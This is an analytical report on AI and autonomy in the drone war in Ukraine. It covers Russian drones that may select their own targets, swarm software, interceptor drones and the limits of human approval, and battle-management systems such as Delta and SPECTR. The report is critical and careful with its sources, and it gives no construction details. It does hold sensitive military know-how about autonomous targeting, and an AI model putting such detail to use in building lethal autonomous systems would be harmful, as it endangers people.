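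Even if every detail of the account is right, the drone had a narrow choice. In the truck example, the crew gives the drone ten kilometres of road and a type of target. Here a person had already chosen the gas station, and the drone chose only which part of it to hit. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that machines were "making decisions to strike", though a person had decided to strike the gas station. But nobody could look at the forecourt before the drone dived, see a young woman running, and stop it.

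### What wreckage can and can't show

Investigators in these cases use parts and software to try to work out who made a decision. Most individual finds have more than one explanation.

| Find | What it suggests | What else would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and Jetson computer | The drone can recognize objects | Navigation by pictures, or tracking a target that a pilot chose |
| Stored terrain pictures | The drone can navigate without satellites | They don't bear on who picks the target |
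| List of object types | Developers trained the drone to find those objects | Software that marks objects on an operator's screen |
| No modem or antenna | Nobody could approve a target by radio after launch | Control through a fibre-optic cable, or a flight to a preset point |

The last two finds are much stronger evidence together than apart. A drone that can't send pictures can't be using its software to mark objects on an operator's screen, and it would hardly need a list of objects if it were only flying to a preset point. That leaves the Zaporizhzhia pattern, in which the crew chooses a site and the recognition software picks the spot. Intact drones are also far better evidence than burnt fragments, which may be missing an antenna or a cable spool that the drone carried.

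An AI computer on board is weak evidence that a drone finds its own targets. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, found an Nvidia Jetson computer in an upgraded long-range Shahed and believed it might recognize targets. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* repeats a Ukrainian officer's description of the drone as a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own. But Mezha, Ukrainska Pravda's technology site, reported that footage of an attack showed operators steering the drones directly.

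The Molfar and AIN investigation makes the same point from an engineering perspective. A system built on a Jetson can find and classify a target, then wait for a person to press a button. Removing the person takes no new hardware or software, so two drones with identical parts could differ in whether a person must approve an attack.

### Lancet and Geran

The Lancet, made by ZALA Aero, is a more expensive Russian strike drone, at around $50,000. A Lancet operator said in an interview that in the last phase of an attack he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA sells for civilian drones to look for fires and faults in energy infrastructure. In combat, the software provides terminal guidance after a reconnaissance drone has found the target, people at a ground station have selected it, and the Lancet has received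 the coordinates and pictures.

ZALA's publicity has also credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, implying that they have the very good automatic tracking this would take. Ukrainian specialists who looked at the footage for CSIS doubted that the attack was automatic even at the end, because the Lancet manoeuvred as if a person were flying it.

Shahed-type drones, which Russia builds under the name Geran, could at first strike only fixed targets entered before launch, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Modified Shahed-136s To Strike Dynamic Targets*. The newer "Seeker" version carries a forward-looking camera and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026) reports that an operator selects a truck or locomotive from about a kilometre away and locks the drone onto it. By late July 2026, Russia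 had begun to fit the same equipment to the Gerbera, a drone that costs about $10,000.

For this, the operator needs live video from far behind the front. bne IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* describes how Russia provides it with mesh radios, which let each drone relay signals for the others.

Reports of the Seeker also show how easily a drone's autonomy can be overstated. Two articles cite Beskrestnov. The Public's *Russia is deploying new ‘Geran-Siker’ drones* says that the drone continues its attack by itself once an operator has designated the target. Lenta.ru's *Советник Минобороны Укарины раскрыл главную особенность новой российской «Герани»* says that it recognizes targets automatically "without an operator". Both might accurately describe the same software, because recognizing a truck and deciding to attack it are separate steps. But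 a reader of the Lenta.ru article would probably conclude that no one chooses the target.

Russia uses this version in large numbers. Российская газета's *Военный осведомитель": Россия применяет дроны "Герань-2 Сикер" в 90 раз чаще* (2026) repeats a count, attributed to Ukraine, of 141 Seekers in March 2025 and 13,153 in June 2026. The count comes from serial numbers, so the later figure could be a running total rather than one month's use. The newspaper, which the Russian government owns, calls these drones "controlled" and says that they are replacing the satellite-guided kind. With this drone, Russia seems to be adding people to the end of the attack, because somebody looks at a Seeker's target before it dives, whereas the old Geran flew to its coordinates without seeing the target.

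### How Western chips get into the drones

Western export controls have made it only somewhat harder for Russia to buy these computers. CSIS searched HUR's database of recovered parts and found 705 from Russian drones that could support AI. Companies headquartered in the United States had made about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory. Chinese companies had made less than 9 percent of the parts, but China is the main route by which restricted chips reach Russia, whether directly or through Hong Kong or other countries. Indian firms have also legally exported restricted electronics, because India hasn't joined the sanctions. Nvidia's Jetson modules are especially hard to control. They cost a few hundred dollars each, and Nvidia sells them to students and start-ups in many countries, so a buyer can resell them without attracting attention. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that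 the modules aren't available in Russia and that it would cut off any distributor who broke export controls, but it can't do much about small buyers who resell them.

### What Russia says it wants

Russian leaders have said openly that they want AI in weapons, but they have been vague about what it should decide. In April 2025 Vladimir Putin told the country's Military-Industrial Commission that AI would define the future of Russia's weapons. He stressed its use in automated command systems, which is closer to machine-led command than to a drone searching for trucks. Two months later he ordered that the next State Armament Programme, a classified ten-year plan, aim to put AI into weapons on a large scale.

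According to CSIS, Russian developers take foreign AI models that anyone can download and adapt them to particular jobs, and Russia isn't trying to match the United States or China in the most advanced AI. A draft strategy for unmanned aviation projects 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and lists autonomous navigation, computer vision and swarm control as research priorities. A draft general AI law, published in March 2026, exempts defence and security altogether.

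Russians closer to the weapons give more detail, though most of it concerns terminal guidance. In July 2026, a drone operator with the call sign Poet told state television that the operator locks onto the target and the drone finishes the attack if the signal drops (Vesti, *Оператор БПЛА "Востока" рассказал, как ИИ помогает дронам атаковать цели*). In September, the military commentator Alexei Leonkov told Lenta.ru that AI helps the Molniya drone against jamming, but he did not say who picks the target (*Военный эксперт раскрыл подробности о российских дронах-камикадзе с ИИ*).

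Viacheslav Pshikhopov, who heads a robotics research institute, came closest to an acknowledgement in October. He told Zvezda, the defence ministry's television channel, that one advantage of AI is that a drone can make a decision without waiting for an operator's commands (*Директор НИИ робототехники объяснил, как ИИ ускорил поражение целей дронами*). He was describing the technology's benefits and didn't confirm that the V2U or any other drone works this way.

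RT reported Beskrestnov's account of self-guided Russian drones without disputing it, under a headline citing experts who say Russia has long used such technology. But RT is a Russian state outlet and had an interest in quoting a Ukrainian official who said Russia was ahead, so its article adds little to his evidence.

### Does any of these drones choose its own targets?

Nearly all the physical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has good reasons to stress the danger. Reports of autonomous Russian drones with American chips strengthen its case for sanctions and for money to build its own. Western accounts provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests, since CSIS relies largely on Ukrainian technical analysis for the V2U, and Meduza and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) both repeat reporting from The New York Times. Still, Ukrainian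 experts don't call every Russian drone autonomous. They said operators choose the Seeker's targets, and they played down the Lancet's attack at sea.

The V2U without a modem is the best candidate for autonomous target selection, and CSIS reasonably concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. It is very likely (perhaps a 90% chance) that Russia has sent out drones whose software picked the exact object to hit when nobody could approve or prevent it. It is less certain (perhaps a two-in-three chance) that the V2U searches an area for any target of a given type, which is harder. Its hardware, software and lack of a link suggest that it does, but no published recording or code shows a V2U finding a target that its crew hadn't already located.

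Russian drones probably began selecting their own targets before Zelenskyy gave his warning, but the evidence doesn't yet show that they do so routinely. Beskrestnov's figure of 30 to 50 V2Us a day dates from May 2025, when the drones probably still carried modems and he thought the Russians were training the software. There is no comparable count for the version without a modem. Ukraine itself described the use of Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia as a test that had begun in May 2026.

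## Drone swarms and interceptors, where one operator cannot approve every action

The V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in late 2025 carried no modem, so nobody could approve their targets once they were in the air. Even with a perfect radio link, an operator may be unable to approve every action if there are too many drones to watch or they arrive too fast. Ukrainian crews face this problem in attack, where software lets several drones divide a mission among themselves, and in defence, where crews send interceptor drones against Russian raids that can exceed a thousand drones a day.

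### Swarmer's software

Swarmer, a company based in Austin, Texas, with teams in Ukraine, Poland and Estonia, makes the best-documented swarm software in this war. The software runs on other companies' drones. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported on its use in combat, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) summarizes the figures. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the software more than 100 times, typically with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight at once. Swarmer had tested groups of up to 25 and was preparing to test 100.

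The drones divide scouting and bombing among themselves. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the operator still decides where to look for targets and whether to attack once the drones have identified one. In the truck example, the operator would mark the stretch of road, the drones would find the truck, and the operator would authorize the attack. The drones would then determine which of them strikes and when. If one crashed, another would take over its job.

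Ukrainska Pravda's headline says the drones locate and strike targets autonomously, but it omits the authorization between those steps. The officer said, "You set the target and they do the rest." *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes that remark and also says a human makes the decisions about lethal force. In these accounts, a person chooses and approves the target, as with terminal guidance, but software does more of the work of finding it.

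However, the operator has looser control over a swarm than over a single drone. The same article reports that an operator can transmit to a Swarmer group only once a minute. A truck travelling at 60 km/h covers a kilometre in that time. If it drives into a village just after the operator approves the attack, an order to stop may come too late.

Coordination also gets harder much faster than the number of drones grows. Any two drones might collide or go for the same target, and *n* drones form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three drones make three pairs, which a person can keep track of, but eight make 28 and 25 make 300. An operator using 25 drones together has to let software handle most of the coordination between them.

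So far, few crews seem to work at that scale. Swarmer's software cut the usual crew from nine people to three (a planner, a navigator and an operator), but with three drones that is still one person per drone. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) that one operator could potentially control 20 drones or more, but that the number was lower in practice. The main limit was preparing each drone on the ground.

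### How common swarms are

Artem Veselov, in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war because people routinely apply it to large Shahed raids. A hundred Shaheds can reach a city together because planners timed their routes. The loss of one drone is a useful test, since in a true swarm the others change their plan without waiting for an order, while drones that each have their own pilot or preset route carry on as before.

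Some systems fall between manual piloting and autonomous swarms. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026) describes one that already carries supplies at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for a group of drones so that they don't collide. The operator can switch between drones with one click and flies them by hand only in the last minutes. The ministry says the Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but doesn't give the starting number. The software does much of the piloting, but the drones don't divide up tasks or decide what to do when they arrive.

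Swarmer's count of its combat use is far larger than the officer's. Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainians had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software. The company put the total at 82,000 by October 2025 and more than 100,000 by February 2026. If every unit had flown about 100 missions, as the officer's had, reaching 70,000 would have taken 700 units. The company is probably counting every flight that uses its software, including flights by single drones.

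These counts are also a poor measure of growth during 2026, because the company was still giving the figure as "over 100,000" in August, according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Its business has certainly grown. It sold shares to the public in March and agreed in September to buy a maker of ground robots for up to $224 million, as Militarnyi's *Swarmer Acquires Ukrainian UGV Manufacturer Ratel Robotics* (2026) reports.

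Small teams of three to eight drones have fought in Ukraine, but there is no public evidence that large swarms do so regularly. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published in July 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, found that nobody had used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. DeepLearning.AI's article, by contrast, called autonomous swarms a "battlefield staple" there. RUSI has the better case, at least for groups of drones that respond to new situations together.

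### How an interceptor catches a Shahed

Air defence has gone much further, because defenders have to keep up with the attackers. Merops, the best-known American interceptor system in Ukraine, comes from Perennial Autonomy, a company that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt launched in 2023. *US deployed more than 20 Merops C-UASs in CENTCOM for Iran operations* (Rozouvan, 2026) lists its parts as a ground control station, a compressed-air launcher and the interceptor, the AS3 Surveyor. The AS3 is a fixed-wing drone about a metre long.

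A radar detects the incoming drone and tracks it to determine its course and speed. The crew launches an AS3 interceptor towards the point where the two paths should cross. Nearer the target, the interceptor can home in with its own thermal, radar or radio sensors if jamming cuts its link, according to C4ISRNET's *Video shows a Ukrainian unit running down a Russian Shahed* (2026). It then rams the target or explodes close by, according to Altman's *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds* (2026).

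The AS3 flies at up to 280 km/h and an ordinary Shahed at about 185. An interceptor that starts five kilometres behind needs a little over three minutes to catch up, during which the Shahed travels almost ten kilometres. Russia's jet-powered Shaheds can exceed 300 km/h, so an AS3 can't catch one from behind. The AS3 has to start ahead of the jet and meet it nearly head-on, at a combined speed of about 160 metres a second. If its sensors pick up the target a kilometre away, the AS3 has six seconds to correct its course.

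Soldiers with guns on trucks face the same problem. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster drones can cut their reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Jet-powered drones have quickly become common. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counted about 350 launches in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) gives 6,473 Shaheds of all kinds for that month, and its interception rates imply that about 4,000 of them were jet-powered.

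Ukraine makes many interceptors of its own. Some are fast FPV drones that a pilot flies into the target, and others need much less help. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors*, from June 2026, describes a system that automates 95 percent of the work from launch to destruction and has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. The operator watches the targets, selects one and gives the command to engage. The system then flies the interceptor to the Shahed, identifies it and attacks. The operator's selection and command must make up most of the remaining 5 percent, but they are the steps that matter for human control.

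It is harder to tell how much the AS3 does alone. Altman cites a Ukrainian defence marketplace, which describes it as able to fly autonomously or under a pilot's control. The manufacturer keeps the details secret. When Лютіков visited Ukrainian crews training on Merops in September 2026, he was not allowed to photograph the drone up close or to photograph its launch.

### Hit rates, prices and production

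The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) reports that Ukraine produced 100,000 interceptors in 2025 and that their success rate was over 60 percent. Zelenskyy has given an average of 68 percent, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills*. Neither figure comes with a definition of a successful mission. At those rates, Ukraine needs about one and a half interceptors for each drone it brings down. Interceptors cost $3,000 to $5,000 each in early 2026, so one kill cost roughly $4,400 to $8,300. A single Patriot missile costs over $3 million and a Shahed as little as $35,000, according to C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026).

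By February 2026, interceptors accounted for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief at the time. One Ukrainian model, the P1-Sun, had brought down more than 3,000 Shaheds that year by late April, a defence ministry adviser said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). In May, Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the government's defence technology cluster Brave1, said that Ukraine could make more than 2,000 interceptors a day. A full year at that rate would give 730,000, seven times the output of 2025. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* reports that he was speaking just after Russia had launched more than 1,300 Shaheds in 24 hours. He said that air defence as a whole hit 97 percent of them, but wouldn't say how many were shot down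 by interceptors.

The AS3 is more expensive, at about $15,000. *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the US Army bought 13,000 in eight days after war with Iran began in February 2026, and had made Merops a permanent programme by October. A German company that plans to build the AS3 near Munich says the system has destroyed more than 4,000 Russian drones in Ukraine (Militarnyi, 2026, *More Than 4,000 Downed Russian Drones Prompt Merops Production in Germany*).

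Some American claims about Merops are hard to believe as they stand. In November 2025 an American general said that Merops conservatively accounted for 40 percent of all Shaheds destroyed in Ukraine. Yet its total of 4,000 drones by May 2026 is smaller than the number of Shaheds Ukraine destroyed in October 2026. The general may have meant a short period or a few regions. A US Army spokesman told Janes that $15 million worth of interceptors had destroyed $200 million worth of Shaheds. At $15,000 per interceptor, that is 1,000 interceptors, which could destroy at most 1,000 Shaheds. Each Shahed would then have to cost at least $200,000, four times the top of the army secretary's range of $30,000 to $50,000. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat* repeats reports of interception rates up to 95 percent, but the AS3 missed a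 manoeuvring target in a Romanian field test in April 2026.

Russia's jet-powered drones made Ukraine's air defence less effective for a time. Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of them in September 2026 and 66 percent in October. Vivdych (2026) reports a rate of 77 percent for one week in late November in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. The new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 percent in early December. These rates cover every kind of air defence, including F-16 fighters, which Drapatyi said shoot down 40 percent of the jet-powered drones, as Fenbert (2026) reports in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*.

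### Twenty-five targets in a minute

Suppose 25 drones come within range of one crew in 60 seconds. The crew has enough interceptors ready for all of them, and software can fly every interceptor. If the operator needs ten seconds to look at each target and approve an attack, they can approve only six attacks in that minute, and the other 19 drones get through without being attacked.

With a success rate of 68 percent, the six interceptors bring down about four drones. One operator approving all 25 attacks would have only 2.4 seconds for each. Five operators could approve them all at 10 seconds each (25 × 10 ÷ 60 is 4.2), provided they split up the targets so that no two approve the same one. Even then, about eight interceptors would miss, and each second attempt would need another approval.

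The total size of a raid matters less than how closely together the drones arrive. Russia's 1,300 Shaheds in 24 hours averaged one every 66 seconds across the whole country, and a single person could have approved attacks on them at that pace without hurrying. But Russian planners choose the routes and timing, and if they know that crews approve targets one by one, they have good reason to send 25 drones over the same crew at once.

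When pilots fly interceptors by hand, approving attacks adds little delay. Each chase occupies a pilot for several minutes, so 25 targets need 25 pilots, and each can approve an attack while flying it. Once software does the flying, one operator can launch all 25 interceptors, and approval becomes the slowest step. As a crew automates more of the work, it gains more by automating approval too.

### Approving a group, an area or a period

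Some manufacturers still require a separate approval for each attack. According to Janes, the Blaze interceptor takes off, finds its target and approaches it by itself, but prompts the operator to confirm the attack once it is in striking range. That works well against one drone, but 25 drones would produce 25 prompts in a minute.

Ukraine has mostly chosen otherwise. "Mostly we use human-on-the-loop," Hrytseniuk told TWZ, meaning that a person can arm or disarm the system and cancel its decisions. He said interceptors hit far more Shaheds when they don't have to wait for a human. He gave no figures, but the example suggests why. An operator on the loop can still examine only six targets in a minute, but the interceptors also attack the other 19, which would go unattacked if each needed the operator's approval.

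A crew can also keep formal approval but have each approval cover more actions. The table compares the options for the same minute, assuming the crew has an interceptor for every target.

| Rule | What the operator decides | Drones attacked | Targets a person examined one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | Whether to attack this drone | 6 | 6 |
| Veto | Whether to cancel an attack already under way | 25, less any cancelled | 6 at most |
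| Approval of a group | Whether to attack everything in this formation | 25 | None |
| Approval of an area for a set time | Whether to attack any drone of this type that enters | 25, and any that come later | None |

An operator can still make a real decision when approving targets as a group. An operator who sees 25 radar tracks crossing the front at the same height and speed has good grounds to treat them all as Shaheds, and may need only ten seconds to do so. The danger is that the group includes something else, such as a friendly aircraft whose path crosses the formation.

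Lockheed Martin, the American arms company, has demonstrated something similar. In its *T-REX Demo*, software launches a group of defensive drones and arranges them as a barrier in front of the attackers. The operator switches the whole group to terminal guidance with a single action, which lets its drones lock onto individual attackers and intercept them.

Approving an area for a set time goes further, because it covers objects that nobody has seen yet. If the operator approves attacks in a box of sky over the Black Sea for 20 minutes, software picks every target inside it. This is autonomous target selection, even though a person approved the box. Hrytseniuk described fixed-wing interceptors near Odesa that fly for hours and destroy a Shahed when they find one. This kind of approval would suit them, but he didn't say who approves their attacks.

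The operator's job also changes from deciding whether one object is a Shahed to knowing what else might enter the box in the next 20 minutes. That depends more on flight plans and contact with other units than on a good camera picture. A small box and a short period limit the harm from a mistake. If the crew makes the box large and renews the clearance every 20 minutes all night, the approval becomes a formality. The same risk arises with software that assigns targets across a whole front.

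### Why people object less to attacks on drones

Someone can firmly oppose letting software choose human targets and still consistently accept letting it choose targets for interceptors. A Shahed has nobody on board who could surrender or turn out to be a civilian, and an interceptor that hits one in open sky kills no one. Waiting for approval may get people killed in the building where the Shahed was going to land, while a delay in striking a truck on a road may only let the truck get away.

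Targets are also easier to recognize in the air. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so its sky contains far fewer kinds of object than its roads do. Navies have used similar automation for decades. The American Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic.

But the argument depends on the target really being a drone. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The risk exists over Ukraine because F-16s and MiGs hunt the same drones as the interceptors. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists helicopters and fighter aircraft alongside drone operators. Russia's switch to jet-powered drones increases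 the risk, because software could tell a propeller-driven Shahed from a fighter largely by its speed, and that difference shrinks as drones get faster.

Human approval doesn't remove this risk either. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence operator mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile, and the crew shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Someone who must approve a target in that time, with no more information than the software has, may well repeat the software's mistake.

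Falling debris can endanger people on the ground even when the target is correctly identified. A Shahed carries a large warhead, and if an interceptor disables it over a city, the warhead may fall on a street and explode. A pilot can sometimes wait until the target is over fields. Software can do the same only if someone has specified which areas to avoid, and whether to attack anyway when the drone is about to reach a power station.

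The last difficulty is that much of the technology works just as well against ground targets. The recognition network in The Fourth Law's drones already covers both tanks and flying objects. Perennial Autonomy sells the Hornet strike drone as well as Merops, and *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO's Eastern Flank* (Hepburn, 2026) describes the US Army acquiring them together. There is no public evidence that the two share targeting software. But a developer whose interceptor can find, follow and hit a moving object has also solved most of the flying problem for hitting a truck, and mainly needs new training images. A rule that lets software attack any Shahed within a defined area of airspace would be easy to rewrite to cover any truck on a stretch of road, where farmers and other civilians may also be driving.

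## Software that tells commanders what to strike

In Ukraine, any machine-led command would probably run through Delta, battle-management software that combines drone video, radio intercepts, satellite images and soldiers' reports into one digital map. Officers use the map to decide which targets are worth attacking and which crew should attack each one.

### From a volunteers' map to the whole army

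Delta grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that flew reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces from 2014. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front, describes how the drones' sightings reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, often after the target had gone. To fix this, the volunteers built a shared map, partly with NATO money. The army mostly kept to paper maps until 2022, when the group's co-founder Yaroslav Honchar used Delta to find weak points in the Russian columns approaching Kyiv. By the summer of 2025, Delta was the whole army's battle-management system.

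In November 2026 Germany signed a letter of intent to become the first foreign country to use DELTA, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026). The deal doesn't include Ukraine's combat data.

Delta is a family of linked programs. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025) lists a live map, a secure chat, a video service called Vezha ("tower") and Target Hub, where units draw up target lists and assign strikes. Another module, Mission Control, has recorded drone missions since early 2026. Recognition software called Avengers scans video in Vezha for Russian vehicles and equipment.

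### One truck, from the camera to the record

James Andreasen, an American Apache instructor who spent six months with the US command that supports Ukraine's army, describes the process in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. The Russian truck on its dirt road would go through it roughly like this:

1. A reconnaissance drone films the road, and the video goes into Vezha. An operator in a command post has about thirty such streams on screen, chosen by unit and area.
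2. Avengers finds a shape that looks like a vehicle, and an alert flashes beside that stream.
3. The operator looks at the picture and labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, perhaps "truck", perhaps just "unknown".
4. The operator publishes it to the Delta map with its coordinates, the time, an image and the name or handle of whoever reported it. Every user with permission sees it at once.
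5. The commander responsible for that area decides whether the truck is worth a drone and which unit should attack. An analyst may correct the label in the meantime.
6. A crew attacks and logs the result. If the drone misses, the next crew can see what the first one tried.

Here the software only identifies the shape as a probable vehicle. People decide what it is, whether to attack it and who does so. Andreasen adds that Ukrainian commanders delegate the authority to attack to the lowest level able to act. So far, Delta seems to have shifted decisions from distant headquarters to local commanders more than from people to machines.

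In the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, the software went a little further and drew coloured frames on the live video, green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange when the two were hard to tell apart. A frame turned red around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged his position, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. Deciding which side a soldier or vehicle belongs to is a much weightier judgement than detecting that something is there, although an officer still had to act on it.

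Delta also affects the choice of target in a way that needs no AI. Drone units earn points for hits that the army confirms in Delta, and whoever sets the points for each kind of target ranks the targets for crews in advance.

### What the official figures measure

According to the most quoted figure for Avengers, the system detects 70 percent of all targets in real time. Janes reports this from a ministry release of August 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) gave the same percentage ten months earlier, along with an average detection time of 2.2 seconds, so either the software hasn't improved or nobody has published a new measurement.

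Euromaidan Press called the 70 percent "accuracy", but Andreasen explains it as the share of enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video that the software finds. On Andreasen's reading, Avengers finds seven of every ten Russian trucks that cross the screen, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the program's alerts are wrong. A program with this detection rate might raise one false alert for every ten real ones, or ten false alerts for every real one, and an operator should treat its alerts very differently in the two cases.

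The detection system may also scan only a small part of the video. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that Delta carries over 75,000 streams a day, or about 2.3 million a month. According to the August release, the detection system was processing more than 100,000 streams a month. If the ministry counted streams the same way both times, the software processes less than 5 percent of them. But the ministry may have counted them differently, since one figure could refer to long recordings and the other to every brief connection.

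The best-known count of detections, 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, dates back to September 2024, according to CEPA's *The Heart of War*.

Troops recorded 105,798 hits under the points scheme in January 2026 and 200,218 in June, according to the Ministry of Defence. These totals include soldiers, vehicles, weapons and shelters hit, and drones shot down. The ministry also mentions 820,000 reports on the results of attacks over the past year. If the monthly total rose evenly, there were about 900,000 hits in the first half of 2026 alone, so the two figures must count different things. Neither shows how many hits began with an alert from Avengers.

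The best figure for the time from detection to strike comes from one officer. A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that at least 20 minutes used to pass between a unit reporting a Russian position and the first artillery rounds. Now it takes three to five. A truck at 60 km/h covers at least 20 kilometres in the old interval and three to five in the new one, so the gain is large if it holds elsewhere. Recognition software can't explain this improvement, because it is used before anyone reports the target. The shared map, the chat and the local authority to fire are better explanations.

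RBC-Ukraine reported in October 2026 that Ukraine's forces were using more than 70 systems based on AI and machine vision to hit targets. That figure counts products, including weapons that steer themselves to a target a pilot chose, so it is very little evidence of how much AI is used in command.

### Tsvok's "war of operating systems"

Danylo Tsvok heads the Defence AI Centre A1, which the defence ministry set up in March 2026 with British support. In June he told Reuters that his goal was a single operating system that would recommend decisions at every level, from individual frontline units to strategic command. It would join weapons and data into "one single living organism". If the war continues, he expects Ukraine's system to be fighting a Russian one within three to five years.

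Some parts of such a system already exist. According to Hunder, AI already flies drones at targets, helps plan operations and analyses data on Russian missile attacks. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) cites an early 2024 Time magazine report that Ukraine's military had begun to plan operations with software from Palantir, an American company that specializes in combining large sets of data. In October 2026, 24 Канал reported on plans to forecast Russian drone attacks with AI, possibly inside Delta.

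Tsvok wants to add a judgement about which targets matter. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), he asks readers to imagine identifying "which chain of Russian targets" it is most important to destroy. In the truck example, the software would recommend hitting every truck that supplies the same gun battery, not just the one on the road.

Good evidence supports part of his claim that the side with more data, better understood, will gain the advantage. Méheut and Konovalova report that Delta combined scattered sightings, each of little use alone, to reveal a hidden Russian artillery crew. Ukrainian drone teams using Delta also did great damage to NATO formations in a 2025 exercise in Estonia. Andreasen reports that at another exercise, in Germany, a platoon-sized Ukrainian unit stopped an American armoured brigade. He credits organization as well as software,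 since the Ukrainian crews were experienced, in direct contact with each other and permitted to act.

Exercises like these can't show how much the software contributed. Data also doesn't replace drones, shells or soldiers, and an army with nothing to fire will lose to a well-supplied one even if its map is better. More data isn't always better either, because some of it comes from enemy decoys. Tsvok is probably right when the two armies are otherwise close to equal. He runs the centre that builds the software, and he told LB.ua that the centre was still working out with the units how to measure what AI contributes.

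### SPECTR, and how 2027 fits with 2030

The first product that comes close to his description is SPECTR. Tsvok revealed it in August 2026 to Méheut and Konovalova, who call it essentially a chatbot for the battlefield. It connects to Delta and other programs and answers commanders' questions. The news agency UNN reported on 25 September, two days after Zelenskyy's speech, that several combat units were already testing it (*Прогнозуватиме дії противника*, 2026). Its tasks include finding patterns in combat data, recommending how to plan operations and taking over routine staff work. Tsvok said it would help soldiers choose effective courses of action and forecast the enemy's next steps.

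SPECTR suggests how Zelenskyy's "next year" and Tsvok's three to five years could both be right. If the trials go well, some brigade staffs will be choosing between plans drafted by software in 2027, while a single network for the whole 1,200-kilometre front will still be years off. Tsvok told the Associated Press in April that full integration might take several more years.

Both forecasts could also be wrong. The trials may show that commanders find SPECTR's advice too obvious or too unreliable to use. The centre has also lost a political patron, Mykhailo Fedorov, who wanted AI to be central to Ukraine's defence but had left his post as minister by late August. Staff who ask a chatbot to summarize last week's attacks haven't handed over any decision. The 2027 forecast will come true only if officers routinely adopt the software's proposals, and no public evidence shows that they do so yet.

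Delta has another AI assistant, already available to all its users, that works as a help desk. It explains how to build a route on the map and handles about a quarter of the questions users submit through Delta's web support window, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users*. Andreasen saw soldiers use general-purpose AI to translate, edit reports, write software and prepare briefings. These uses speed up a headquarters' work without choosing targets, but a summary that omits an important detail can still mislead the officer who reads it.

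### Russia's systems

Russia has a partial counterpart to Delta called Svod. Deputy defence minister Dmitry Shcherbinin described it in November 2026 in Kommersant's *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»*. Its linked services give troops information about the air, the ground and the radio spectrum, and let neighbouring units exchange target data. By September all six of Russia's force groupings were using it "to one extent or another", which could mean anything from daily use by every battalion to a few screens at headquarters.

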